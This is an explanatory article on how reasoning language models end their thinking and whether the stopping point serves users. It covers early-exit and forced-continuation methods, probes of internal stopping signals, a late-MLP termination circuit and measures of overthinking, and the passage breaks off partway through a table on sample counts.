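# How reasoning models decide when to stop thinking, and whether their stopping rules serve users

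## What it means for a reasoning model to stop thinking

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate thinking before it gives its answer. Given a hard equation, it may write several thousand words of algebra, including false starts and rechecks, before the two-line answer the person asked for. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek can all work this way. In most uses, nobody tells the model how long to think, and the model ends the thinking through its own output. When it stops determines how long the person waits, much of what they pay, and sometimes whether the answer is right.

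A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a piece of text about a word long or less. At each step, the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both the answer and the thinking tokens that come before it. An end-of-thinking token marks the boundary between the two, and everything after it counts as the answer.

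A reasoning model stops thinking when the software draws the end-of-thinking token from the vocabulary. This token has some probability, usually tiny, at every step. No separate component checks the work and decides when to stop. Because the draws are normally random, the same question can produce 900 thinking tokens on one run and 3,000 on the next, so researchers often sample many trajectories (a trajectory is one run of thinking on one question) before generalizing about a model's habits.

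Reasoning models do their extra work in the thinking tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that these models don't compute more deeply per token than the ordinary models they were developed from. Their gains come from having more text to build on. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that thinking accounts for a median of 94.7% of inference cost (the cost of running a model, as opposed to training it) across the reasoning runs it covers. Buyers usually can't inspect the thinking tokens. Customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface pay for these tokens but don't see them, according to the company's documentation page *Reasoning models*.

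### How models came to think at length

Researchers had known since 2022 that a language model does better on multi-step problems if the prompt asks it to work step by step. In 2024, developers began training models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the result; Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the first well-known product of such training. It solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o, and its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time thinking. OpenAI published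 little about the method, but *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives much more detail. DeepSeek-AI's researchers rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its thinking between an opening and a closing tag, but the reward didn't depend on how soon the model closed its thinking. During training, the responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI lists overthinking on simpler questions among the finished model's limitations, meaning that the model continues after more thinking has stopped improving the answer.

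### Four ways for thinking to end

Usually, the model emits the end-of-thinking token on its own. A long task may contain several such endings, because some current models can think again between uses of tools such as web search.

A model may also skip thinking entirely. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes its Claude models' thinking as adaptive, meaning that the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. Users can influence this with an effort setting, which guides how much the model thinks without fixing a number of tokens. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Claude, tells customers that Claude will almost always think at the default setting but may skip thinking on some simpler problems at lower settings. Skipping thinking is therefore also a stopping decision, and it can be a bad one. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning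 Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) cites studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned even when explicitly told to go straight to the answer, while models that had learned to reason by imitating worked examples consistently followed the instruction.

A model may also stop thinking because it reaches a cap, a fixed limit on tokens. What the user gets then depends on how the engineers built the cap. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) insert the end-of-thinking token once the model has used up its allowance, optionally followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model then gives the best answer it has. A cruder cap counts all output tokens, both thinking and answer, and halts the model at the limit. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Responses API* (2026), one developer described a response that came back marked incomplete, with tokens used on reasoning and no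 message.

The last possibility is early exit, in which an outside rule ends the thinking when some signal crosses a threshold. When the model writes "Wait", a word that often introduces a recheck, a method called DEER elicits a trial answer and stops the thinking if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. Another method, DynaSoR, elicits trial answers at regular intervals and stops the thinking once they agree. Both methods can then insert the end-of-thinking token for the model.

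*‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting an end-of-thinking token does not always stop a model from thinking. The researchers applied DEER and DynaSoR to four openly available models on five sets of mathematics and science questions, and looked for cases in which a model later wrote another end-of-thinking token in the middle of what should have been its answer. Averaged over the five sets, QwQ-32B did this on 34% of questions under DEER and 23% under DynaSoR. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs did it on 16% and 28%, respectively. The other two models stayed below 3%.

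The text before the second token looked a lot like more thinking. It contained the "Wait"s, which almost vanished after that token. In 168 cases from the DeepSeek model, this text tended to be longer when the exit had cut more thinking (a correlation of 0.67). Koh and colleagues also compared types of ending for the same model, using DEER on one set of competition problems. A second token never appeared when the model had ended its thinking by itself, but it appeared in about 40% of cases where DEER had cut 90% or more of the thinking.

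That breakdown covers one model and one set of problems, so the zero may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that a model can keep working on a problem after the end-of-thinking marker. Counting only the tokens before the marker will therefore overstate savings for some models, so it is safer to count the whole output.

### Forcing a model to go on

The opposite intervention, forced continuation, prevents the model from ending its thinking. Whenever the model is about to produce the end-of-thinking token, Muennighoff and colleagues block the token and add the word "Wait" to the text. The model then continues as if it had written "Wait" itself. In their example, the model is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It goes through the letters, arrives at 2 and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and arrives at 3.

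On the 2024 AIME problems, forced continuation raised the accuracy of the researchers' model from 50% to 57%. With only 30 problems, that means 17 correct answers instead of 15, which could easily be luck. Accuracy had flattened by the time the researchers had stopped the model from ending its thinking six times, and doing so too often could send it into repetitive loops.

Even so, the technique is useful for examining a model. An experimenter who lets the model stop on its own sees one answer, at one length. Cutting the thinking short shows what the model would have answered earlier, and forcing it to continue shows what it would have answered later. Repeating this over enough questions gives accuracy as a function of length. That isn't enough to determine where the model should have stopped, because a gain in accuracy may not justify ten times as much thinking.

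### When thinking ought to stop

The standard this calls for is older than language models. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to 1968, when Matheson observed that one can choose computations by how much they should improve a decision, and when I. J. Good independently suggested controlling a chess program's search in the same way. The standard reference is Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*; "rational metareasoning" is reasoning about how much to reason. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the central quantity, the value of a computation *c* to an agent with beliefs *b*:

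VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[ max over *a*′ of E(*U*(*a*′) | *b*′) − max over *a* of E(*U*(*a*) | *b*) ] − cost(*c*)

Here *U*(*a*) is how good action *a* turns out to be, and *b*′ is the agent's beliefs after the computation. The bracketed term compares the best action available after the computation with the best one available now. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. A computation that cannot change the agent's choice is worth nothing, even if it makes the agent more confident, so rechecking an answer is useful only when the recheck might change it.

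For a reasoning model the action is the answer, and the person whose gain counts is the user. Let *p*(*n*) be the chance that the answer is correct if thinking stops after *n* thousand tokens, *v* what a correct answer is worth to the user, and *c* the cost of a thousand tokens, covering both the price and the wait. The net value of stopping at *n* is then

*V*(*n*) = *v* × *p*(*n*) − *c* × *n*

and thinking should go on as long as some later stop has a higher expected *V* than stopping now.

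Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% after 1,000 tokens, 70% after 2,000, 72% after 4,000 and 71% after 8,000, and that a correct answer is worth 100 cents.

| Thinking tokens | Accuracy | Net value at 2 cents per 1,000 tokens | Net value at 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 58 cents | 59.8 cents |
| 2,000 | 70% | **66 cents** | 69.6 cents |
| 4,000 | 72% | 64 cents | **71.2 cents** |
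| 8,000 | 71% | 55 cents | 69.4 cents |

When a thousand tokens cost 2 cents, the best stopping point is 2,000 tokens, because the next 2,000 would cost 4 cents and add two points of accuracy, worth only 2 cents. At 0.2 cents per thousand, those same tokens cost 0.4 cents, so the best stopping point is 4,000. The best stopping point changes at a price of 1 cent per thousand. Even if tokens were free, 8,000 would be too many, because accuracy has begun to fall by then.

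The two columns have the same questions and model and differ only in the user's costs. The stakes can also change how long the model should think. At 2 cents per thousand tokens, a user should also prefer 4,000 tokens if a correct answer is worth more than 200 cents to them, or if it is worth 100 cents but they would lose more than 100 cents by acting on a wrong one.

This test is stricter than some used in the literature on early exit. *ESTAR* (2026), for instance, defines a stopping point as safe if forcing the model to stop there would produce the same answer as its full thinking. This is a sensible way to check that an exit rule doesn't make answers worse, and it works without knowing the right answer. But the definition counts a stop as safe even when it preserves a mistake, and a user in a hurry may be better off with a stop it counts as unsafe.

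In the example, *p*(*n*) is an average over many questions. On a particular question, the model may have the answer after 300 tokens or still be far from it after 4,000, so a rule that takes account of the trajectory so far could do better than every fixed length in the table.

A stopping rule also needs to look more than one step ahead. Suppose that in the example accuracy reached 80% after 16,000 tokens. At 0.2 cents per thousand tokens, stopping there would be worth 76.8 cents, more than anything in the table. Yet a rule that compared 4,000 tokens only with 8,000 would stop at 4,000, because the next step is a loss. Hay and colleagues show that a rule that assumes at most one further computation generally tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one. It never continues when the ideal rule would stop.

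Finally, some seconds of waiting can matter more than others. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, consider automated laboratories, where a reaction may have to stop after 35 seconds. Until the deadline, a longer wait does such a user almost no harm. If the model's answer arrives after it, the system carries out a preset action instead, and even a good answer is worthless.

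The probability of the end-of-thinking token depends on the model's training and the preceding text, and a typical question doesn't mention how much the answer matters or how long the user can wait. Effort settings let the user convey this roughly; the values OpenAI lists run from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Apart from random variation, two people who send the same words at the same setting get the same amount of thinking, even if one is checking a drug dose and the other is settling a bet.

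## Finding what triggers the stop inside a model

At some point in a model's thinking, the end-of-thinking token goes from a very unlikely next token to the most likely one. To find out why, researchers can track its probability as the model works, search the model's internal numbers for information about stopping, or change those numbers and see whether the model stops. Only the last method can show what causes a stop, because the other two find only correlations. These methods require access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes from openly available models, most of them small.

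### Watching the token's rank

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts these scores into next-token probabilities. In *SyncThink*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) ranked the tokens by score and tracked the position of the end-of-thinking token, where rank 1 is the most likely next token. They used three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

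Li and colleagues describe four phases in the token's rank. It drops below 10,000 while the model restates the problem, then recovers to about 1,000 as the model finds an approach. It moves between 100 and 1,000 during the long middle phase, rising when the model seems to finish a sub-step and dropping when it starts to check or backtrack. At the end, the token climbs steadily to rank 1.

They also cut the thinking short at different points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Accuracy levelled off after about 60% of the thinking, but the token's median rank at that point was still around 1,000. So having done enough thinking to answer apparently doesn't make the model stop.

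Their method, SyncThink, inserts the end-of-thinking token once its rank is at or below a threshold:

threshold = *t* × e^(−0.8*H*), rounded down

Here *t* is the number of tokens so far and *H* is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. After 1,000 tokens, the threshold is 1,000 if the next token is almost certain and about 200 if *H* is 2. A rank of 1,000 is far from a natural stop, so in a long run the rule can fire almost anywhere in the middle stretch. When it fires depends heavily on elapsed length, so the method's success is weak evidence that the rank tracks whether the model has thought enough.

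With the 7-billion-parameter model, SyncThink averaged 62.0% over four sets of questions, against 61.2% for full thinking, and used less than a third of the tokens. The paper's abstract presents these figures as results for all three models, but they are for this one only. The other two averaged 75.5% and 60.0% with SyncThink, against 75.9% and 59.7% with full thinking. In all three models, accuracy rose on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and fell on the other three sets. The 7-billion-parameter model had scored 30.3% on GPQA with full thinking and 32.8% with none, so thinking was lowering its accuracy there and removing some of it could help.

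### Reading length from the model's internal state

A model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model computes the next-token probabilities from the final version. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that researchers fit to predict some quantity. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden state contains information about that quantity, but the model may not use it.

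In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict how many thinking tokens a model would write, based on its hidden state at the tag that opens the thinking, before it had written any. They tested the probe on a held-out tenth of the problems in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. The predictions correlated with the actual numbers at over 0.8 in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For one model the correlation was 0.84, which means the predictions account for about 70% of the variation in length.

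Harder problems take longer, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also predict length. Predicting length therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has a plan. Sheng and colleagues examined difficulty directly by subtracting the average hidden state for the easiest level from the average for each of the four harder levels. The four differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction and were larger for harder levels.

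They then steered the models by adding a multiple of this direction to the hidden state or subtracting one from it. Adding made the thinking longer and subtracting made it shorter, while the length of the answer stayed the same. Subtracting also raised the logit of the end-of-thinking token, and had far less effect on the logits of randomly chosen tokens. Shorter thinking generally lowered accuracy. Somewhat longer thinking raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 61% to 67%.

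This is causal evidence that something like perceived difficulty affects when a model stops. It doesn't show that the model sets itself a length and works towards it. Nearly all the models belong to the Qwen family or build on it, so the result may not hold for other models.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results but avoids the word "plan". Its main experiments used ordinary assistant models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and predicted the end of the whole response rather than the end of the thinking. Excluding two artificial counting tasks, a probe reading the hidden state at the end of the prompt made errors 57% to 88% as large as those from always guessing the median length. For one model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the length and wording of the prompt alone gave about half of this improvement, so some of what a probe finds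 in the hidden state is also available from the text of the question.

The estimate also changes as the model writes. Merzouk and colleagues found that a probe reading the current hidden state was clearly better than a simple countdown from the first estimate in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, the estimate of remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", and barely moved at comparable points elsewhere. This could mean that the model now has more work ahead or, as Merzouk and colleagues point out, only that the probe gives weight to the word "Wait".

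They could also change response length by steering along the probe's direction. In one model, steering at one layer moved the average response from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. The effects were erratic at the two other layers they tried. They didn't test a random direction for comparison, and they leave open whether a model normally uses the estimate.

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can roughly predict which tenth of a reasoning model's thinking a token comes from, though less accurately in long runs. Also giving the probes information from the question didn't consistently help, so by the middle of the thinking, the current hidden state seems to contain most of the information a probe can use.

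*ROM* (2026) examines a boundary that matters more to users, the point at which thinking stops being productive. Using 61 responses by Qwen3-8B to problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish the last 20 tokens before this point from the first 20 after it. The probe was right 85.9% of the time. A classifier given only the words was right 63.4% of the time, and one given only the tokens' positions did no better than chance. The probe's score rose at the boundary rather than gradually before it.

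So the hidden state changes when the useful work is over, but in these responses the model continued. A signal that a probe can read doesn't necessarily make the model stop.

### The termination circuit

Finding what triggers the stop requires intervening inside the model. In a July 2026 forum post, a researcher used GSM8K problems to trace the stop through Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers.

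The researcher began by finding out when the model had its answer. They cut each run at various points, added a cue such as "The final answer is", and looked for the earliest point from which the forced answer was correct and stayed correct. Accuracy collapsed when they replaced the model's thinking with thinking from a different problem, so the model was drawing on its own work. In the post's summary, the answer is settled about halfway through the thinking, but in its body the median is about 30% of the way through, and the post doesn't explain the difference. On either figure, the model usually kept thinking long after the answer was settled.

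Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the hidden state at each token separately. The researcher measured how much each of these components contributed to the logit of the end-of-thinking token at the moment the model stopped thinking. The MLP in layer 27 supplied about 40% of the logit, and the top eight components, mostly MLPs, supplied 71%. Attention heads added very little directly. The token's logit stayed far below those of the leading alternatives throughout the thinking, even after the answer was settled, then rose above them in a single step when the model wrote its final answer sentence.

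In one experiment, the researcher took the final answer sentence from a run, such as "So the final answer is 723", and inserted it into the middle of the same run's thinking. If stopping depended on the sentence alone, the sentence should trigger it whatever number it contained, but if stopping depended on having the answer, the sentence shouldn't be necessary.

| Sentence spliced into the thinking | Runs in which the model would stop next |
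|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer, after the answer was settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own correct answer, before the answer was settled | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A random sentence with no answer | 0% |

The researcher concludes that the model stops when it has just written an answer that matches the one it has already computed. This would explain a good deal of overthinking, because the model may not write down its answer as soon as it has one, and the two can't match until it does.

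The large gap between 94% and 8% is convincing evidence that the number matters, but it is less clear what the number has to match. Once the answer is settled, it may already appear in the written thinking, and the model could be comparing the new sentence with that text instead of with a value it holds internally. Splicing the sentence only into runs where the number hasn't yet appeared would distinguish these explanations. The experiment also used only correct answers. If agreement with the model's own result triggers the stop, a wrong result should trigger it just as well, which would mislead users who take the stop as a sign that the model has checked its work.

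Two further interventions support the account. Disabling the top four MLPs at the ends of sentences prevented the model from stopping, although its text remained coherent. Copying the internal state from the real stopping point to an earlier sentence boundary made the model stop there in about 99% of cases. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a state copied from late in the network may already contain the decision to stop.

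The small effect of attention may seem odd, because the 2025 paper *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* reports that disabling as few as three attention heads can prevent a model trained for a single task from verifying its answers. An MLP processes only one token's hidden state at a time, so if stopping depends on comparing a new answer with earlier work, attention heads must first bring information about that work to the current token. The three heads may do this, with the late MLPs acting at the final stage. This is only a plausible reading, because the experiments used different models and one looked at verification rather than stopping.

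The researcher found the same late MLP mechanism in Qwen3-8B and in Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on MATH-500 problems. But this is one person's work on fairly small models, and every problem had a short, definite answer. A request for an essay or a travel plan has no such answer to match, so we can't infer from this study what ends a model's thinking on those requests.

### What comes before and after the token

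Koh and colleagues' work on inserted end-of-thinking tokens, discussed earlier, provides some independent support. In ordinary runs on MATH-500, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model often wrote its final answer in a box, the format the prompt asked for, immediately before it ended its thinking. Early-exit rules usually inserted the token where there was no boxed answer. When the model kept thinking and later wrote a second end-of-thinking token, it frequently wrote a boxed answer just before it. Putting a phrase before the inserted token to announce the transition to the answer cut the share of runs with a second token from 16.3% to 0.1%, averaged over five sets of questions.

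They also increased the attention the model paid to the inserted token while it wrote its answer. Second tokens fell to 3.8% of runs, the answers became almost half as long, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. Increasing attention to the token just before the inserted one made second tokens more common. When they blocked second tokens outright, the answers got longer and accuracy fell to 69.4%.

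But attention only partly explains the second tokens. In QwQ-32B, the same intervention under the same exit rule reduced second tokens only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model wrote a second token in 60% of runs even when the researchers skipped its thinking. Koh and colleagues attribute this to a learned habit.

### Sudden jumps, gradual climbs and steering

The forum study's sudden jump conflicts with the steady final climb that Li and colleagues describe. Some of the conflict may come from the choice of measure. A token can climb from rank 1,000 to rank 10 and still have almost no chance of being chosen, so its rank can improve steadily while its probability stays near zero until the last step. Averaging can also hide jumps, because the median of many runs that jump at slightly different points looks like a slope. But Li and colleagues see the climb in an individual run too, and they studied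 different models, so the difference may be real. Plotting rank and logit together for the same runs would settle whether it is.

The results on steering also conflict. Sheng and colleagues changed the length of thinking by steering along a single direction, but the forum researcher found no direction that would make Qwen3-1.7B stop at an ordinary point in the middle of its thinking. The best candidate had only about 20% of the effect of copying the full internal state. Steering could make the model stop when it had just written an answer, and strong steering could partly override the check on the number.

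These results are compatible if steering works by changing the odds of stopping. Suppose a model has a 1 in 150 chance of stopping after each sentence, and steering lowers this to 1 in 200. The average length rises from 150 sentences to 200, but steering doesn't determine whether the model stops at any particular sentence. Equally weak steering in the other direction would shorten the thinking without making the model stop at a chosen point.

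Steering might also affect length indirectly, by changing how soon the model states an answer. Sheng and colleagues found that steering changed the logits of words associated with reasoning as well as the logit of the end-of-thinking token. The apparent difficulty of the question may therefore influence how long the model explores and rechecks before answering, and the written answer may then trigger the stop. One could test this by steering a model towards shorter thinking and checking whether its answer sentence, like the stop, comes earlier.

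### Do models "implicitly know" when to stop?

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim, in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, that reasoning models can already detect the right time to stop, but that the usual token-by-token sampling hides this ability.

Their evidence comes from a search over many possible trajectories. It scores each partial trajectory by its average log-probability:

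Φ = (1/*k*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | question, tokens before *i*), summed over the *k* tokens so far

A trajectory scores well if the model assigned a high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.9, Φ would be about −0.11; at 0.8, it would be about −0.22. Because Φ is an average, a trajectory's length alone doesn't lower its score.

With a search width of four, the program keeps four partial trajectories. It extends each one with its eight most likely next tokens, which makes 32 candidates, and keeps the four with the highest Φ. As soon as the end-of-thinking token is among a trajectory's eight options, the program treats that trajectory as finished and has the model answer. Huang and colleagues also tried stricter versions that required the token to be among the top six or top four. As a control, they ran the search with a score based only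 on the probability of the newest token.

They tested these versions with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on 100 random problems from MATH-500.

| Method | End token must be in the top | Accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 84% | 3,126 |
| Search, newest token only | 8 | 79% | 1,712 |
| Search, newest token only | 6 | 82% | 2,022 |
| Search, newest token only | 4 | 89% | 2,176 |
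| Search, whole trajectory | 8 | 92% | 2,213 |
| Search, whole trajectory | 6 | 92% | 2,221 |
| Search, whole trajectory | 4 | 91% | 2,212 |

On 100 problems, scoring whole trajectories gave eight more correct answers than ordinary sampling and used 29% fewer thinking tokens. The strictest search based only on the newest token came within three correct answers of that, a difference too small to mean much on so few problems. The clearest benefit of whole-trajectory scoring was a more robust search. Without it, accuracy fell to 79% when the search accepted the end token too readily.

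The token counts cover only the trajectory that the search returned. The search also extended the trajectories it discarded, so a user wouldn't save 29% of the computation by running it.

This may not show that the model can detect when to stop, because a search has more chances to stop than a single run and would shorten the thinking even if the model stopped at random. SAGE, the practical version of the method, samples whole steps of reasoning instead of single tokens. With a width of two, it draws four possible next steps for each of two trajectories, or eight per round. Suppose each step had a 2% chance of ending the thinking, regardless of how the work was going. A single run would last 50 steps on average, while a search that accepted the first ending among eight draws would last about seven rounds.

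It wouldn't produce more accurate answers, though, and Huang and colleagues have a point here. The model's probabilities contain information that can be used to identify good short trajectories. On the trajectories with the highest scores, the end-of-thinking token typically ranked first when it appeared, so the stricter acceptance rules made little difference.

But using that information requires comparing trajectories, which is impossible within a single run. After 2,200 tokens of a rambling solution, the model has no access to the neater solution it might have written, and the end-of-thinking token can remain unlikely. The forum study suggests that the search may be finding trajectories that happen to state the answer early, after which a confident stop follows naturally.

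The acceptance rule also accounts for some of the reduction in thinking length. Huang and colleagues compared their search with ordinary beam search, which also keeps several high-scoring candidates. With four candidates each, on 100 MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,655 tokens under beam search and 2,946 under theirs. They explain that beam search often discards a trajectory that has just ended, either immediately because a continuing one scores higher, or after keeping it for a while. Their search accepts the ending as soon as it is available. In those cases, the researchers' rule ended the thinking even though the model's own scores favoured continuing.

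### Teaching a single run to stop sooner

Huang and colleagues then tried to train this benefit into the models. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against others to the same question. In their version, SAGE-GRPO, two of the eight answers to each question came from the search and six from ordinary sampling. After training, the models answered with a single run and no search. Each cell below gives accuracy and average response length in tokens.

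| Model and problems | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | SAGE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2024 | 51.9%, 11,305 | 52.5%, 8,424 | 55.3%, 6,422 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench | 46.6%, 11,707 | 45.1%, 7,512 | 45.4%, 5,972 |

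Across six sets of mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2.1% and 44.1% fewer tokens. The accuracy gains were mostly in the weaker models. Qwen3-8B lost about a point on two of the harder sets, while its responses became roughly half as long. Ordinary GRPO also shortened responses, perhaps because training limited the question and response together to 9,216 tokens. Only the difference between the last two columns is therefore due to the search.

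The retrained models stop sooner in a single run, so a model can learn whatever the search found. But Huang and colleagues report that SAGE-GRPO moved the models further from their starting point than ordinary GRPO did, which they attribute to the efficient patterns differing markedly from the original ones. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original models could already detect when to stop and only needed the right sampling method to show it.

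## Measuring thinking that adds nothing or does harm

In the forum study of Qwen3-1.7B, the model usually kept thinking long after it could have given its final answer. To measure how common this is, researchers need to know what a model would have answered at each point in its thinking and whether that answer was right.

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024) was the first systematic attempt to measure unhelpful thinking. When asked "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, produced a 901-token response containing 13 solutions. The first solution took 39 tokens and gave the answer 5. Later ones counted objects, subtracted to check the sum, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. On this question, reasoning models used on average about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary language models.

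Chen and colleagues then used another language model to divide responses to three sets of mathematics problems into solutions, each containing an explicit answer. Among responses that contained the right answer, the first solution had it more than 92% of the time. To measure the surplus, they divided the number of tokens up to the first right answer by the total in the response, scored responses without a right answer as zero, and averaged over all the problems. The "2+3" response scores 39/901, or 4.3%. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 52.3% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51.0%. Both models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones, although the hard problems took more tokens overall.

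Counting solutions in the text misses answers that a model could give but hasn't yet written. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares the answers a model gives when forced to answer partway through its thinking with the judgments of a monitor that reads the thinking and looks for an answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mainly require recall, the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On harder questions, the model needed the thinking to answer accurately. Counting solutions therefore understates the amount of unneeded thinking on easy questions.

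### Cutting one trajectory at many points

Researchers now get around this by interrupting the model. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, use a procedure they call step-wise truncation probing:

1. Sample one complete trajectory and keep its text fixed.
2. Divide the text at blank lines, then merge short pieces until the steps average about 256 tokens.
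3. At each boundary, including the very start and the very end, keep the thinking so far, discard the rest and insert the end-of-thinking marker.
4. Sample 16 answers from that point and record the share that are right.
5. Plot that share against the number of thinking tokens kept.

All the points on the resulting curve belong to the same trajectory, so the curve avoids a problem with comparing short and long trajectories, where the long ones tend to come from harder questions.

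Guan and colleagues take two measures from the curve. Let *L*(*k*) be the number of thinking tokens in the first *k* steps, *P*(*k*) the share of right answers at that point, and *n* the total number of steps. Let *k*\* be the earliest point at which *P* reaches its highest value. Then

Overthinking Ratio = 1 − *L*(*k*\*) / *L*(*n*)

Accuracy Degradation = *P*(*k*\*) − *P*(*n*)

Suppose a trajectory has 2,000 thinking tokens and gives these results:

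| Thinking tokens kept | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 16 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 12 |

The model's highest score is 14 out of 16 (87.5%), which it first reaches at 1,000 tokens. Half of its thinking comes after that, so the Overthinking Ratio is 50%. Its final score is 12 out of 16 (75%), so the Accuracy Degradation is 12.5 points.

### Results for six models

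Guan and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 models and three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The 963 questions came from MATH-500, three years of AIME, the science set GPQA and the programming set LiveCodeBench. Each of the six models produced 16 trajectories per question, for a total of 92,448 across all models.

On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy ended 9.03 points below its peak. These averages differ greatly across the four groups of questions.

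| Questions | Accuracy with no thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

Full thinking is far better than none in every row, so these figures don't support switching thinking off. The amount of surplus thinking is a poor guide to how much harm it does. MATH-500 has the most surplus thinking and the smallest loss of accuracy, partly because models that get nearly everything right have little accuracy to lose. GPQA has much less surplus thinking, but its loss is nine times as large. Going by these numbers, overthinking mostly wastes users' time and money on MATH-type questions, but on GPQA-type questions it may also lose them right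 answers.

Two trajectories from the same model on the same question also differed, by an average of 20 points in Overthinking Ratio and 10 points in Accuracy Degradation. If those differences are real, even a token limit chosen for that question would stop some trajectories too early and others too late.

However, *L*(*k*) does not count tokens in the answer. After each cut, the model could write an answer of up to 4,096 tokens, and the prompts asked it to reason step by step. A model whose thinking was cut early could therefore do some of the work in its answer, much as Koh and colleagues observed after inserting end-of-thinking tokens. Some of the 64.3% may be work that an earlier stop would move into the answer rather than eliminate.

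### How luck raises the peak

The share of right answers among 16 samples is only an estimate, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high by chance. Suppose that thinking makes no difference to a trajectory, and the chance of a right answer is 50% at each of 30 positions. (An average trajectory in the study has about 32 steps.) Each position will average eight right answers out of 16, but the best of the 30 will average 12, or 75%. The last position will still average 50%, so the measured Accuracy Degradation will average 25 points even though the chance of a right answer never changed.

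The effect on the Overthinking Ratio is harder to predict. In this example no position is better than the first, so the true ratio is 100%. The measured ratio would average only about 59%, because the position that scores highest by chance can be anywhere in the trajectory. But if accuracy is still rising slowly near the end, a lucky early result makes accuracy appear to peak too early, and the ratio comes out too high.

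Luck matters most when the chance of a right answer is close to 50%. With 16 samples, the standard error is 12.5 points at a true accuracy of 50%, and about 5 points at 95%. This difference probably explains some of the contrast between GPQA and MATH-500. Luck also explains some of the variation between trajectories on the same question, since the peak would shift even if the trajectories were equally good throughout.

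Guan and colleagues tested how much the number of samples matters by recalculating both measures with fewer of the recorded answers.

| Answers per position | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.1 points |
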